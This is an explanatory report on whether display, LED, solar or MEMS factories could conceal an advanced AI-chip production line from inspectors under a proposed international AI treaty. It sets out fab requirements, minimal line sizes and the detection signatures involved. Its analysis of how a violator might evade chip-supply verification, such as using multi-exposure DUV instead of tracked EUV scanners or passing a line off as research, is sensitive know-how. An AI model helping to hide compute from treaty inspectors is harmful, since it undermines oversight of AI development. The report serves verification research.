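# Display, LED, Solar and MEMS Factories as Possible Cover for Advanced Chip Production

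## What it would mean to hide a chip line in another kind of factory

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Factories that make flat-panel displays, light-emitting diodes (LEDs), solar cells and MEMS (microscopic moving parts and sensors, such as the accelerometer in a phone) look much like fabs. They also use filtered air, purified water for rinsing and toxic gases. This similarity matters to arms control because researchers have proposed treaties that would limit or track the chips that AI systems run on. A state that signed such a treaty and wanted to break it might try to make chips in a building that other countries know as a display or LED plant.

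### How a fab makes a chip

A wafer is a disc of very pure crystalline silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern plants and less than a millimetre thick. The fab builds transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, on the wafer and then adds the layers of metal wiring that connect them. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022 that treaty drafts use as a unit of computing power, has about 80 billion transistors in a little over eight square centimetres. One wafer has room for about 60 chips of that size.

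A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, with a label such as "28 nanometre" or "7 nanometre". Smaller numbers mean denser and more efficient chips, though the labels stopped matching any real dimension on the chip long ago. A logic line is the full set of tools that makes processor chips on silicon wafers. It counts as advanced if it makes chips at the 7-nanometre class or finer.

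In lithography, a machine projects the image of a mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other tools then etch or deposit material where the pattern allows. This cycle repeats dozens of times, with each layer aligned to the previous one within a few nanometres. Older lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet light (DUV, 193 nanometres), while the newest use extreme-ultraviolet light (EUV, 13.5 nanometres), which prints finer lines in a single exposure.

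A particle that lands on the wafer at the wrong moment can break a circuit, so all this happens in a cleanroom, a hall with constantly filtered air. The international standard for cleanrooms grades the air from ISO class 1, the cleanest, to class 9. For class N, the greatest number of particles of D micrometres or larger in a cubic metre of air is

C = 10^N × (0.1 / D)^2.08

For ISO 5 and particles of half a micrometre, the bracket is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which raised to the power 2.08 gives about 0.0352. Multiplying by 10^5 gives a limit of about 3,520 particles per cubic metre. Each ISO class changes the limit tenfold, so ISO 6 allows 35,200 and ISO 4 allows 352. The formula covers only particles, so a room can meet ISO 5 while stray atoms of gallium or copper, far too small to be counted, settle on wafers and spoil the transistors.

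Modern fabs keep wafers in minienvironments, small sealed zones that are far cleaner than the surrounding room. Wafers travel in closed boxes and pass straight from them into the tools. The room can therefore be much dirtier than the chips would tolerate, so an inspector who measures only the room's air cannot rule a chip line in or out.

### Why a treaty would watch chip production

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval above 10^22. Inspectors would track chips because outsiders cannot see the arithmetic, whereas chips are physical,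 expensive and specialised, and frontier AI takes thousands of them. They would find the existing chips, follow each new one from the fab to a monitored data centre, and monitor its use there. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a site known to the inspectors.

A single fab outside this system could undo it by making chips that nobody had counted. The draft is therefore stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. A production line can keep making chips for many years, while a chip is useful for a few, and a country might join, build up a supply chain and then withdraw. Other proposals also put inspectors in fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, suggests both visits and continuous monitoring.

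All of this works only on plants that inspectors know about. A state declares a site by formally reporting it and its activities under a treaty; an undeclared site is one that the state has kept out of its reports. Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) built its original safeguards around the facilities that states reported, and repeatedly missed the ones they hid. Baker counts four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear sites. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly on tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War.

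Baker also lists three ways a state could make AI chips in secret: under-reporting a declared fab's output, putting undeclared machines in a declared fab, or building an undeclared fab. A logic line inside a display plant fits none of these neatly. The plant operates openly, with permits and a payroll, but inspectors would not have it on their list if the treaty requires only chipmakers to declare their sites.

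### Shell, shared site and borrowed tools

The claim that a display or solar plant "could be a chip fab" has at least three meanings, and evidence for one does little to support the others. In all of them, the "host plant" is the factory that officially makes something else.

The modest version uses only the shell, meaning the structure, floors, and empty cleanroom and utility space, without production tools. Whoever takes it over must still obtain every tool and complete the fit-out, which includes finishing the cleanroom and installing the pipes, exhaust, power and tools. The host's materials are a smaller worry because its production has stopped or never began, though residues may remain. The main problem is that the host has no product to account for the plant's activity. If a display plant draws power day and night but buys no glass and ships no panels, its power use needs another explanation.

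A chip line could instead share a working site. The host would continue production while the logic line ran in a closed-off part of the same building or next door. The host's production would help explain deliveries, waste and a large electricity bill, but its chemicals could contaminate the wafers and its workers might notice the line. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors verify the design of data centres, including during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms, as the IAEA already does at nuclear sites. The same check would suit a shared factory if inspectors could get in.

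The boldest version of the idea, that the host factory's own tools could make the chips, has the least support. Display plants have lithography machines, but these print lines a micrometre or more wide on large sheets of glass. Advanced logic chips are made on round wafers, and their finest lines are dozens of times narrower. A MEMS foundry comes closer because it etches silicon wafers, though usually at line widths that processor makers stopped using decades ago.

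Reusing a factory's building is easily confused with reusing its tools. When a company converts an old display factory to chip work, that shows the building was usable, but it is not evidence that display tools can print transistors. "Chip work" may also mean either the front end, where the transistors and wiring are made, or only advanced packaging, which joins finished chips and memory into one module and has less strict building requirements.

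### How hard researchers think a covert fab would be

Published judgements on secret fabs are brief, often a few sentences in a paper about AI treaties generally, and most suggest that such fabs would be hard to build. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult". Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, and EUV machines and other critical components come through a narrow supply chain that governments could track. Few people know how to design or make such chips, so tracking those people might help as well. Scher and Thiergart expect that these measures could probably prevent covert production for years, but they have low confidence in most of their feasibility estimates, which assume political will on the scale of the American response to the September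 11 attacks.

Scher and colleagues, writing in November 2025, also argue that the advanced chip supply chain would be hard to copy in secret, because a few companies hold most of the market at key steps. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. They caution, however, that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips.

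The difficulty of running a covert fab depends heavily on foreigners controlling the tools, and a state with its own toolmakers is less dependent on them. EUV is also not strictly necessary for making advanced chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre-class processors with DUV machines by exposing some layers several times. A treaty body that monitored only ASML's EUV shipments would miss a production line that used this method.

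Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that tracking new chips is feasible because it involves few plants and suppliers, and that it would become substantially harder if the supply chain spread out. Barnett therefore wants governments to keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept verification later. The paper also considers a way of making AI chips without today's huge fabs, but finds it unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Scher and Thiergart, however, allow that superintelligent AI might find new ways to make advanced chips and so bypass the monitoring.

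In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because the necessary size and complexity make them infeasible to build, and that this will probably stay true for the coming years. But the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that it has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. As the limit in a treaty falls to match, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the required fab to become smaller and simpler until secret construction is feasible. Even then, they think inspectors would fail to find hidden data centres before they failed to find hidden fabs, because a fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centre its chips went to.

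Making fewer chips would not spare a violator much equipment, because each layer needs printing, etching and measuring whether the batch is large or small. Output is already a small part of the problem. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 processors. At 60 to the wafer, even 100,000 H100-sized chips would fill fewer than 2,000 wafers if every chip worked, and several times that at realistic yields. A large fab starts thousands of wafers in a week. The fab would be simpler if an older process node became good enough. Scher and colleagues guard against something like this by counting every chip at 28 nanometres or finer as advanced, a much broader category than the 7-nanometre class.

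The other step, from "larger" to "easier to detect", holds well for a plant built for the purpose in an empty field. Koopmanschap and Barten's own work on data centres shows why it may hold less well for a host plant. They explain that a data centre with 10,000 H100s stands out from above because it needs rows of cooling towers beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3 percent of smaller ones. A display factory is already enormous and already has cooling towers, so a chip line inside it may not create the same mismatch between building and equipment.

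The agreement among these papers should also count for less than four independent findings would, because Scher, Thiergart and Barnett all wrote at MIRI, Barnett co-authored the draft treaty, and Koopmanschap and Barten base their model of a monitored world on that draft.

### The argument in five premises

The suspicion about host plants can be stated precisely enough to test. A display, LED, solar or MEMS plant works as cover for an advanced logic line only if:

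1. the building can hold the line;
2. the host's materials do not ruin the wafers;
3. power, water and exhaust look normal for the declared product;
4. the tools arrive unnoticed;
5. no inspector has both a right and a reason to enter.

All five premises have to hold for years, since a line takes a long time to build and more time to produce working chips in quantity. If each premise had an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the cover would survive about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is invented, and the premises are probably not independent. A government that controls its customs service and environmental agency can keep both quiet, so premises 3 and 4 hold or fail together, at least as far as domestic records go. Multiplying the chances would then make the cover look weaker than it is.

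Satisfying one premise can also make another harder to satisfy. In an empty factory, the wafers are easier to protect than in a working one, but the utility bills are harder to explain. Using the host factory's own tools would make premise 4 unnecessary, but those tools cannot make advanced chips.

If premise 1 or 2 fails, the line can't make working chips, whether or not anyone is watching, because the scanner shakes or the transistors leak. If premise 3 or 4 fails, the line still runs and leaves only a clue, such as a strange exhaust reading or an odd purchase, which somebody must notice and have the power to follow up. Baker finds that in nuclear cases, satellite pictures, news reports and tips were typically only suggestive, and that the IAEA's older agreements gave it little authority to settle its doubts at undeclared places. It could ask questions, but the answers did not always match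 the records. Syria, for example, told the agency that one suspect consignment was meant for shielded radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, while the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration.

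## What an advanced logic line needs from its building

A building can house a logic line only if it suits the line's most sensitive tool. The building's air, floor and ceiling requirements come from the manufacturing process, which prints extremely small patterns and sends each wafer back through the same kinds of machine about a hundred times.

### From bare silicon to wiring

The line first separates the future transistors from one another. Etching tools cut shallow trenches into the silicon, and other tools fill them with glass and polish the surface flat, so that current cannot leak from one transistor into its neighbour. In a FinFET, the kind of transistor in 7-nanometre processors, the silicon between the trenches stands up as thin fins.

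The line then builds the transistors, in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow from a region called the source to one called the drain. It lays a temporary gate across the fins, grows crystals of silicon or silicon-germanium on either side as the source and drain, and then replaces the temporary gate with an insulating film a few nanometres thick and several layers of metal. TSMC had used these fin-based transistors, called FinFETs, since its 16-nanometre node, but Lammers reported from a December 2024 conference that the company was replacing them at 2 nanometres with transistors made of stacked silicon sheets, each with the gate wrapped around it.

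Contacts are metal plugs that reach down through an insulating layer to the source, drain and gate. The line builds the wiring above them, one level at a time. For each level it deposits an insulator, etches trenches and holes into it, fills them with copper and polishes away the excess. The toolmaker Applied Materials expects AI processors now in development to have more than 20 metal layers and over 2,000 miles of wire, according to *The Angstrom Era Explained* (2026).

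Every patterned layer needs its own lithography step. AnandTech's *A Visit to Intel's D1X Fab* gives 80 to 120 masking steps for a processor, each with deposition, lithography, etching, cleaning and inspection, which makes 400 to 600 operations. The true count must be higher, since Applied Materials counts more than 500 steps for the newest type of transistor before any wiring.

Only a minority of these trips need EUV, and DUV machines print the rest. Samsung's 3-nanometre process reportedly has 20 EUV layers and its 2-nanometre process has in the high twenties, according to a Korean report relayed in TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024). In a line without EUV, each repeated DUV exposure adds depositions and etches. Intel's experience with the newest EUV machines suggests how many steps repeated exposures can add. SemiAnalysis reports that on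 one metal layer, a single exposure on a "high-NA" scanner, which has larger optics and prints finer lines, replaced three exposures on an ordinary EUV scanner and more than 40 process steps.

All three leading foundries now mass-produce 2-nanometre-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. A treaty violator could settle for the 7-nanometre class, which TSMC first produced in 2018 with DUV alone. Some of the most striking building requirements therefore apply to frontier lines but not to every line a treaty would forbid.

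### Clean air, and what particle counters miss

Published figures for room cleanliness vary considerably. *Meeting ISO 14644 Standards in Cleanrooms*, a guide from the particle-counter maker TSI, lists ISO 1, 3 or 5 as typical for chipmaking, with the stricter classes for lithography, etching and deposition. The strictest classes usually apply inside the minienvironments, and the surrounding room is often ISO 5 or 6.

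Some rooms do have to be exceptionally clean. NanoFab Reflection is a research building in Albany, New York, designed around a high-NA scanner. Lab Design News' *Anchoring NY’s $10B Plan* gives the cleanroom's limit as ten particles per cubic metre at about a tenth of a micrometre, which matches ISO 1. Fans change the air more than 90 times an hour. The cleanroom covers about 4,600 square metres under a ceiling 6.7 metres high, so it holds roughly 31,000 cubic metres of air, and the fans move at least 2.8 million cubic metres an hour. If the air flows evenly from ceiling to floor, it sinks at about 17 centimetres a second. Moving the air this way takes a full level of fans and filters above the cleanroom and a return path below it.

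Particle filters do not stop stray gases such as ammonia, acids and ozone, which are known as airborne molecular contamination. The problem dates from the 1990s, when ammonia in cleanroom air began to neutralise the acids that make modern lithography coatings work, and spoiled the printed lines. Later, 193-nanometre laser light turned sulphur dioxide into tiny crystals on masks and lenses. IRDS's *Yield Enhancement* (2024), part of an international technology roadmap that chipmakers and their suppliers help to write, describes both cases. The roadmap's limits around lithography tools are typically a few molecules of a contaminant per billion molecules of air, and it recommends one to two per billion for acids and bases near inspection tools.

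Ozone can damage a wafer within seconds. IRDS modelled how long clean silicon can sit in air before it collects 10^10 oxygen atoms per square centimetre, the limit for some critical steps. That is about one oxygen atom for every 70,000 silicon atoms on the surface. With ozone at one part per billion, the wafer reaches the limit in 5 to 50 seconds. At a tenth of that concentration it takes ten times as long, because the damage depends on concentration multiplied by time. Outdoor air commonly contains tens of parts per billion, so an unprotected wafer would last a second or two at most by the same arithmetic.

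Fabs protect the wafer directly, for example by flushing the closed boxes with clean gas. IRDS has dropped its room-wide limits for these contaminants because each fab divides control of them differently among the outside air, the room and the wafer's immediate surroundings. An inspector therefore has no standard reading for a chip plant's air to compare with a suspect plant's. The contaminants come mostly from the fab's own chemicals and from poor exhaust, and outside air matters mainly in congested areas.

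An advanced logic line needs a steady room temperature because silicon expands as it warms. A 300-millimetre wafer grows by about 780 nanometres across its width for each degree Celsius, while a modern scanner must align one layer with the next to within about a nanometre. The scanner measures and corrects much of the expansion and controls its own temperature far more tightly than any room could, but the room must be steady enough for those controls to work. Lab Design News gives 68 degrees Fahrenheit (20 degrees Celsius) and 45 percent humidity for the Albany cleanroom.

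### How still the floor must be

Engineers grade floors using vibration criteria (VC) curves. Vibration combines slow and fast movements, so they split it into frequency bands and measure the floor's root-mean-square velocity, a kind of average speed, in each. A floor meets a criterion if no band between 8 and 100 hertz exceeds the limit. Tools in the same class tolerate different amounts of movement at different frequencies but roughly the same speed, so the limits are set in terms of speed.

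From VC-A to VC-E, each grade permits half the floor speed of the one before. The distance the floor moves is its speed divided by 2π times the frequency. At VC-D and 10 hertz, that is 6.35 micrometres a second divided by 62.8, or about 0.1 micrometres. The table converts the values in *Environmental Vibration Criteria*, published by Newport, which sells vibration-control equipment.

| Criterion | Speed limit (micrometres per second) | Movement at 10 hertz (nanometres) | Finest detail it suits (micrometres) |
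|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 406 | 6,500 | not given |
| VC-A | 51 | 810 | 8 |
| VC-B | 25 | 400 | 3 |
| VC-C | 13 | 200 | 1 |
| VC-D | 6.4 | 100 | 0.3 |
| VC-E | 3.2 | 50 | 0.1 |

Newport describes fab designers as aiming for VC-D to VC-E, which it considers right for lines 0.3 micrometres wide, a 1990s dimension. *Vibration prediction and control in microelectronics facilities* (Gordon, 1996) shows measurements from a fab of that period that came close to its VC-D target. The finest lines on current chips are more than ten times narrower than 0.3 micrometres, and floors have not improved in proportion. Newport expected lines of 0.18 micrometres and below to need active isolation, in which sensors and actuators cancel the movement that gets through the floor.

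ASML's NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner, aligns layers to within 0.9 nanometres, as van Gerven reports in *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. Even a VC-E floor can move about 50 times that far at 10 hertz, and the machine has to compensate for the difference. A floor that slightly exceeds the VC-D limit may therefore still be usable with better isolation under the tool. An ordinary office floor vibrates at more than 60 times that limit and is unusable without reconstruction.

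Some parts of the building need to be stiller than others. Intel's online fab tour describes a two-sided building with an extra-thick concrete and steel floor on the lithography side. An earlier Albany building, NanoFab Xtension, has a quiet room for electron microscopes on a slab six feet thick, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *CNSE Readying NFX Fab for G450C, EUV Efforts*. A small line would need only a modest quiet area, so an inspector with a vibration meter would learn more from one unusually still bay than from the plant's average vibration.

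The machines that keep a cleanroom running also make it vibrate. In the typical fab Gordon describes, the process floor sits directly above a level of vacuum pumps. At NanoFab Reflection, engineers divided the complex into three separate structures to stop vibration from travelling between them, and mounted the chillers on springs. A working host plant has its own pumps and chillers, and anyone who added a lithography bay would have to isolate it from this equipment, whose vibration the original designers had no reason to limit.

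### Levels, ceilings and cranes

A fab has several floors, and the visible cleanroom is the smaller part of the building. Intel's tour lists a utility level with power distribution, a "sub-fab" with vacuum pumps and chemical valve boxes, the cleanroom, and fan levels above. In AnandTech's *The GlobalFoundries Fab 8 Tour and a Junior Editor's Thoughts*, a reporter recounts hearing on a tour of the New York State plant that the sub-fab had six times as much space as the cleanroom. The whole NanoFab Reflection building, at 310,000 square feet, is also about six times the size of its 50,000-square-foot cleanroom. A single-storey hall has enough floor space for the tools but little room for the equipment that supports them, unless the builder adds levels or puts the pumps alongside.

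EUV scanners make this worse. They need large vacuum systems and a powerful laser to drive the light source, so their equipment below the cleanroom may cover more floor than the scanner, according to an article in Semiconductor Digest (2021). At Intel's Fab 34 in Ireland, the scanner has about 700 connections for power, gases, chemicals and other supplies, and extends through four levels, from the basement to a crane in the ceiling. Engineers Ireland reports that the builders added ten feet to the standard ceiling height to fit the cranes that assemble the machine.

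High-NA machines are larger still. Intel says its first one weighs more than 150 tonnes. It arrived in Oregon in over 250 crates, 43 freight containers and 20 trucks. The Albany building has 22-foot ceilings for its machine, instead of the usual 15 feet, and a separate area where workers wipe down the crates before they enter the cleanroom. Lab Design News compares the scanner with a double-decker bus, which covers about 28 square metres. If all 150 tonnes stood on that area, the floor would carry more than five tonnes per square metre, some 20 times the usual allowance for an office. That is a rough upper figure, since some of the weight sits on other levels and a pedestal spreads the rest.

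A tall bay with a heavy overhead crane and a thick pedestal gives an inspector reason to ask questions if the plant's declared product doesn't need them. An ordinary ceiling is much weaker evidence that a plant isn't making advanced chips, because the line could use immersion DUV scanners, which print through a film of water. These scanners are heavy and sensitive to vibration, but they have no vacuum chamber around the optics and no tin-plasma light source, and the raised ceilings at Fab 34 and Albany were built for EUV machines. A rule that cleared every building under 22 feet would miss a DUV line.

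Other features of a modern fab are needed because it handles so many wafers. Cheshire and Brown, writing in a structural engineering magazine, describe fabs that hang their wafer storage from the ceiling, where robots collect the boxes. The roofs of these fabs have to carry heavier loads. A line that starts 280 wafers a month fills about 11 standard boxes of 25 wafers. People could move these on carts, so the roof would not need the extra strength.

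Even a building that began as a chip fab may not suit a newer line. Arizona State University runs a research centre in a plant that Motorola built in 1996. According to the university's *Semiconductor Cleanroom Facility Guidelines*, selective renovation has not brought the plant fully up to current practice, and its cleanroom is too small for the expected growth. The university was judging the plant for modern research and limited manufacturing, which is close to how a hidden line would use it. However, a government with a pressing motive might accept conditions that a university would not.

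### How small a line could be

Suppose a state wants 100,000 AI accelerators a year, the top of Barnett's range for training one frontier model, and each has a single die (one chip cut from the wafer) of 800 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 88 such dies if none were lost at the edge. A standard approximation subtracts the partial dies around the rim:

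dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A) = 88 − 24 = 64

r and d are the wafer's radius and diameter, and A is the die area. With about 60 usable positions and a yield of 50 percent, each wafer gives 30 working dies. The line then needs about 3,300 wafers a year, or 280 a month.

A secret line would probably have a lower yield, at least at first. In the simplest model of yield, defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a die, so the share of dies that work is e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. For a die of eight square centimetres, a 50 percent yield means about 0.09 defects per square centimetre and a 20 percent yield means 0.2. At 20 percent, the line needs about 700 wafers a month. Designers can reduce the loss by switching off damaged parts of a die and using the rest.

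The assumption of one die per accelerator is also outdated. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* lists 26 by 33 millimetres as the largest area that the company's ordinary EUV scanners can expose at once, which limits a conventional die to 858 square millimetres. Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processors already join two dies of nearly that size. Applied Materials expects leading processors now in development to contain more than 300 billion transistors, almost four times as many as an H100. With two dies each, 100,000 accelerators take about 560 wafers a month at 50 percent yield and 1,400 at 20 percent. Since each such accelerator does far more computing than an H100, a violator who cared about total computing power would need fewer of them.

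| Dies per accelerator | Yield | Wafers per year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3,300 | 280 |
| 1 | 20% | 8,300 | 700 |
| 2 | 50% | 6,700 | 560 |
| 2 | 20% | 16,700 | 1,400 |

An advanced line's floor area does not shrink in proportion to its output. GlobalFoundries' expansion in Singapore added 23,000 square metres of cleanroom for 450,000 wafers a year, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board, or about 0.6 square metres for each wafer started per month. At that ratio, a line starting 280 wafers a month would need about 170 square metres. The Singapore plant makes older kinds of chip with fewer steps, so an advanced line would need more area per wafer, but even three times that area would be too small for a working line.

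The calculation fails because even a very small line needs whole scanners. ASML's TWINSCAN NXT:2050i, an immersion DUV scanner, can print 295 wafers an hour. At full speed, it would take about 95 hours to process 280 wafers a month with 100 exposures each, and it would be idle for the other 630 hours or so. If 20 of the layers were printed on an NXE:3800E, an EUV scanner that prints over 220 wafers an hour, that machine would have about 25 hours of work a month. Etching and deposition tools are often much slower, and some steps might need two or three machines, but most of the line would be idle for lack of wafers.

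The floor area depends mainly on how many different kinds of tool the process requires. AnandTech describes Intel's fab as having hundreds of kinds of machine and about 20 of each, while Intel counts about 1,200 advanced tools in a typical fab. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 20 machines of even 100 kinds would make 2,000. A minimal line might have between 100 and 300 tools. It could not share all of them between steps, because fabs usually keep wafers that carry copper away from the tools that build transistors. Dividing the area of the Singapore cleanroom by Intel's tool count gives about 19 square metres per tool, including its share of the aisles, so the minimal line would need roughly 2,000 to 6,000 square metres of cleanroom. This estimate mixes two companies and two kinds of fab, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

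Small lines with published floor areas fall in the same range. NanoFab Xtension has a cleanroom of about 4,200 square metres, which two research programmes share, and NanoFab Reflection next door has 4,600. Both belong to a larger complex, so neither has to contain every tool. If a hidden line had the same ratio of building to cleanroom area as Reflection, it would need a total floor area of between 12,000 and 37,000 square metres.

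That total would change little between 280 and 1,400 wafers a month, because the extra wafers would mostly use up idle time. So a treaty that tolerated fewer uncounted chips would not push a violator into a smaller, less visible building. A line with that much idle equipment also could not pay for itself. The only legitimate plants that look like it are research and pilot lines, so an inspector should expect to be told that the line is for research.

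The finished wafers would still need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to become AI accelerators, and the hidden line supplies neither. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with eight memory chips on top of a base chip, so 100,000 H100s need half a million stacks and four million memory chips. Memory fabs make those chips with a different process and different tools. A state without its own memory industry would have to import the stacks or draw on a stockpile, and inspectors could count those stacks outside the building.

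## Flat-panel display plants

Display makers build larger cleanrooms than any other industry close to chipmaking. They also make transistors, by coating a surface with thin films, printing patterns on them and etching away the excess. A display plant is therefore the most obvious place to look for a hidden logic line. But display makers work on sheets of glass, sometimes more than three metres long, and their transistors are far larger than those in a processor.

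### How a factory makes a panel

Each pixel of a modern screen has at least one transistor to control its brightness. Glass contains no usable semiconductor, so the factory deposits a semiconductor film on it to make the transistors, which are called thin-film transistors (TFTs). In *Oversized cleanrooms assume huge role in emerging flat-panel display production*, O'Halloran, Grout and Pettengill divide liquid-crystal display (LCD) production into three parts. The array part builds transistors and capacitors on one sheet of glass. The colour-filter part prints red, green and blue areas on another sheet. The cell part joins the two sheets, fills the gap with liquid crystal and cuts out the panels. This last part is closer to light industrial assembly than to chipmaking.

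The array's layers are thick. Semiconductor Digest describes a common type of LCD transistor with a 300-nanometre metal gate, followed by 530 nanometres of insulation and 100 nanometres of amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure. Aluminium wires and a transparent indium tin oxide electrode complete the circuit. The insulation is more than a hundred times thicker than the equivalent film in a 7-nanometre processor.

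Each patterned layer needs a mask. An amorphous-silicon array takes four or five. Cunningham's *A Process for Using Oxide TFTs over LTPS TFTs for OLED-TV Manufacturing* gives six for transistors made from a metal oxide and ten for low-temperature polysilicon (LTPS), a silicon film that a laser has turned into small crystals. Manufacturers try hard to reduce the number, and the process in *6 Mask LTPS CMOS Technology* uses six masks instead of the conventional nine. The most complex phone screens need about a dozen, compared with 80 to 120 for an advanced processor.

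Glass also limits the temperatures a factory can use. Semiconductor Digest gives a limit of about 450 degrees Celsius for LTPS, while a logic line briefly heats wafers to around 1,000 degrees to make the source and drain conduct well.

The pixels in an organic light-emitting diode (OLED) screen produce their own light, so the screen needs no liquid crystal. According to Cunningham, each coloured dot needs a capacitor and at least two transistors, one to pass the signal and one to control the current that lights the dot. The factory evaporates organic materials onto the finished transistor array in a vacuum, then seals them under glass or a stack of thin films because moisture, oxygen and particles cause dark spots.

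### Sheet sizes and line widths

The industry sorts its plants into generations by the size of the glass sheet. Bigger sheets allow bigger televisions, and the lines on them are usually coarser. The table combines O'Halloran and colleagues' Generation 5 figures from the early 2000s with those for the machines in Nikon's *FX Series General Catalog* (2025). Overlay is the error a machine may make in aligning one layer with another.

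| Generation | Sheet (metres) | Area, in 300 mm wafers | Finest lines (micrometres) | Overlay (micrometres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 × 1.25 | 18 | 5–10 | not given |
| 6 | 1.5 × 1.85 | 39 | 1.0–1.5 | ±0.23–0.27 |
| 8 | 2.29 × 2.62 | 85 | 1.5 | ±0.40 |
| 10.5 | 2.94 × 3.37 | 140 | 2.2–3.0 | ±0.50 |

Phone screens mostly come from Generation 6 plants and large televisions from Generation 8.5 and 10.5. The newest plants make OLED screens for laptops and tablets on Generation 8.6 glass. Samsung Display, BOE, TCL CSOT and Visionox are building such lines, according to OLED-Info's *8.6-Gen AMOLED production lines*. Samsung is putting its line where it used to make LCDs. *China's next-generation production line to bring thinner, cheaper displays* (闫, 2026) reports that BOE's line in Chengdu began mass production in June 2026.

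### The building compared with what a logic line needs

O'Halloran and colleagues, who design cleanrooms, describe a Generation 5 plant in Asia with three levels of 350,000 square feet (about 32,500 square metres) each. Its cleanroom was five times larger than that of the biggest American 300-millimetre chip plant of the time. A minimal advanced logic line needs perhaps 2,000 to 6,000 square metres of cleanroom, so one level has more than enough area for it.

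A display plant running at capacity, however, has no spare floor space. Single tools are 20 to 40 metres long and 7 to 10 metres wide, so 15 of the largest cover 6,000 square metres, as much as the whole logic line. A state would find room only where display production had shrunk or stopped, as it has in the older Taiwanese plants that chip companies are now buying. The usual layout also makes it harder to hide anything. Display makers prefer a "ballroom", one open hall without internal walls, because their tools are big and varied. A logic line in a ballroom would need new partitions, which an inspector could find by comparing the hall with the original drawings.

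It is unclear how many people would notice the partitions. O'Halloran and colleagues describe the movement of glass in new plants as almost entirely automated, but McIlvaine, a cleanroom market analyst writing at about the same time, describes thousands of gowned workers in these halls.

Display plants provide unusually good cover for tall lithography bays, which are normal there but would raise questions in an LED or sensor plant. Canon makes a Generation 6 lithography machine that is 6.4 metres tall, and its Generation 8 machines are 6 metres tall. The cleanroom in Albany designed around a high-NA EUV scanner has a 6.7-metre ceiling. The height below the floor is a better sign of an EUV scanner, which needs a large laser and vacuum equipment underneath it, while a display machine doesn't.

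Floor load is harder to compare because few figures for display buildings have been published. Canon's Generation 8 machines each cover 127 square metres, so even one weighing 150 tonnes, as much as Intel's high-NA scanner, would load the floor at about 1.2 tonnes per square metre. The scanner's load is more than five tonnes per square metre. A floor that safely carries display tools might therefore need a new pedestal under an EUV scanner. Immersion DUV scanners are lighter and would put less load on the floor.

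Display plants also have looser vibration limits than chip fabs, according to O'Halloran and colleagues, who do not say how much looser. The Newport criteria allow a rough estimate. VC-B or VC-C suits most of the lines in the table above, while chip fabs aim for VC-D or VC-E, so a floor built to the display limits could have two to eight times the vibration velocity of a fab's. An operator making chips there would have to stiffen or isolate the lithography bay, but not the rest of the hall.

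Display plants and chip fabs have similar levels of airborne particles in their rooms. O'Halloran and colleagues give ISO 4 for areas where glass is exposed, ISO 6 for the general production area and ISO 7 for the rooms where workers clean incoming glass and pack finished panels. Most of the big tools stand in minienvironments. Many chip fabs keep their rooms at ISO 5 or 6, so the display hall is already about clean enough to house a logic line's sealed boxes.

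The demand for clean air comes from the size of the product. O'Halloran and colleagues give target yields of 80 to 90 percent. A 65-inch television panel has an area of about 11,600 square centimetres. For a 90 percent yield, the random-defect model requires

D = −ln(0.9) / 11,600 ≈ 0.000009 defects per square centimetre

The same formula gave 0.09 for a large processor die at 50 percent yield, so the television maker can tolerate only about one ten-thousandth as many fatal defects per square centimetre. Repairs ease this requirement somewhat, but it keeps getting stricter. Applied Materials' *New Generation 10 Fabs Enable Bigger Brighter Better TV Displays* calls for a tenth as many particles as in Generation 8.5 plants. Cunningham and McIlvaine are both concerned with particles somewhat smaller than a micrometre, but a particle a few tens of nanometres across is enough to break a wire in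 an advanced chip. A display maker has little reason to measure particles that small.

Display plants also control airborne molecular contaminants less strictly than chip plants do. In the mid-2000s, McIlvaine reported little concern about these contaminants in LCD plants because they barely affect how the panels work. OLED plants, however, must at least keep water and oxygen away from their organic layers. A logic line would need its own chemical filters and purged wafer boxes. These would not be difficult to install in a large hall, but a maker of LCD televisions would struggle to explain them.

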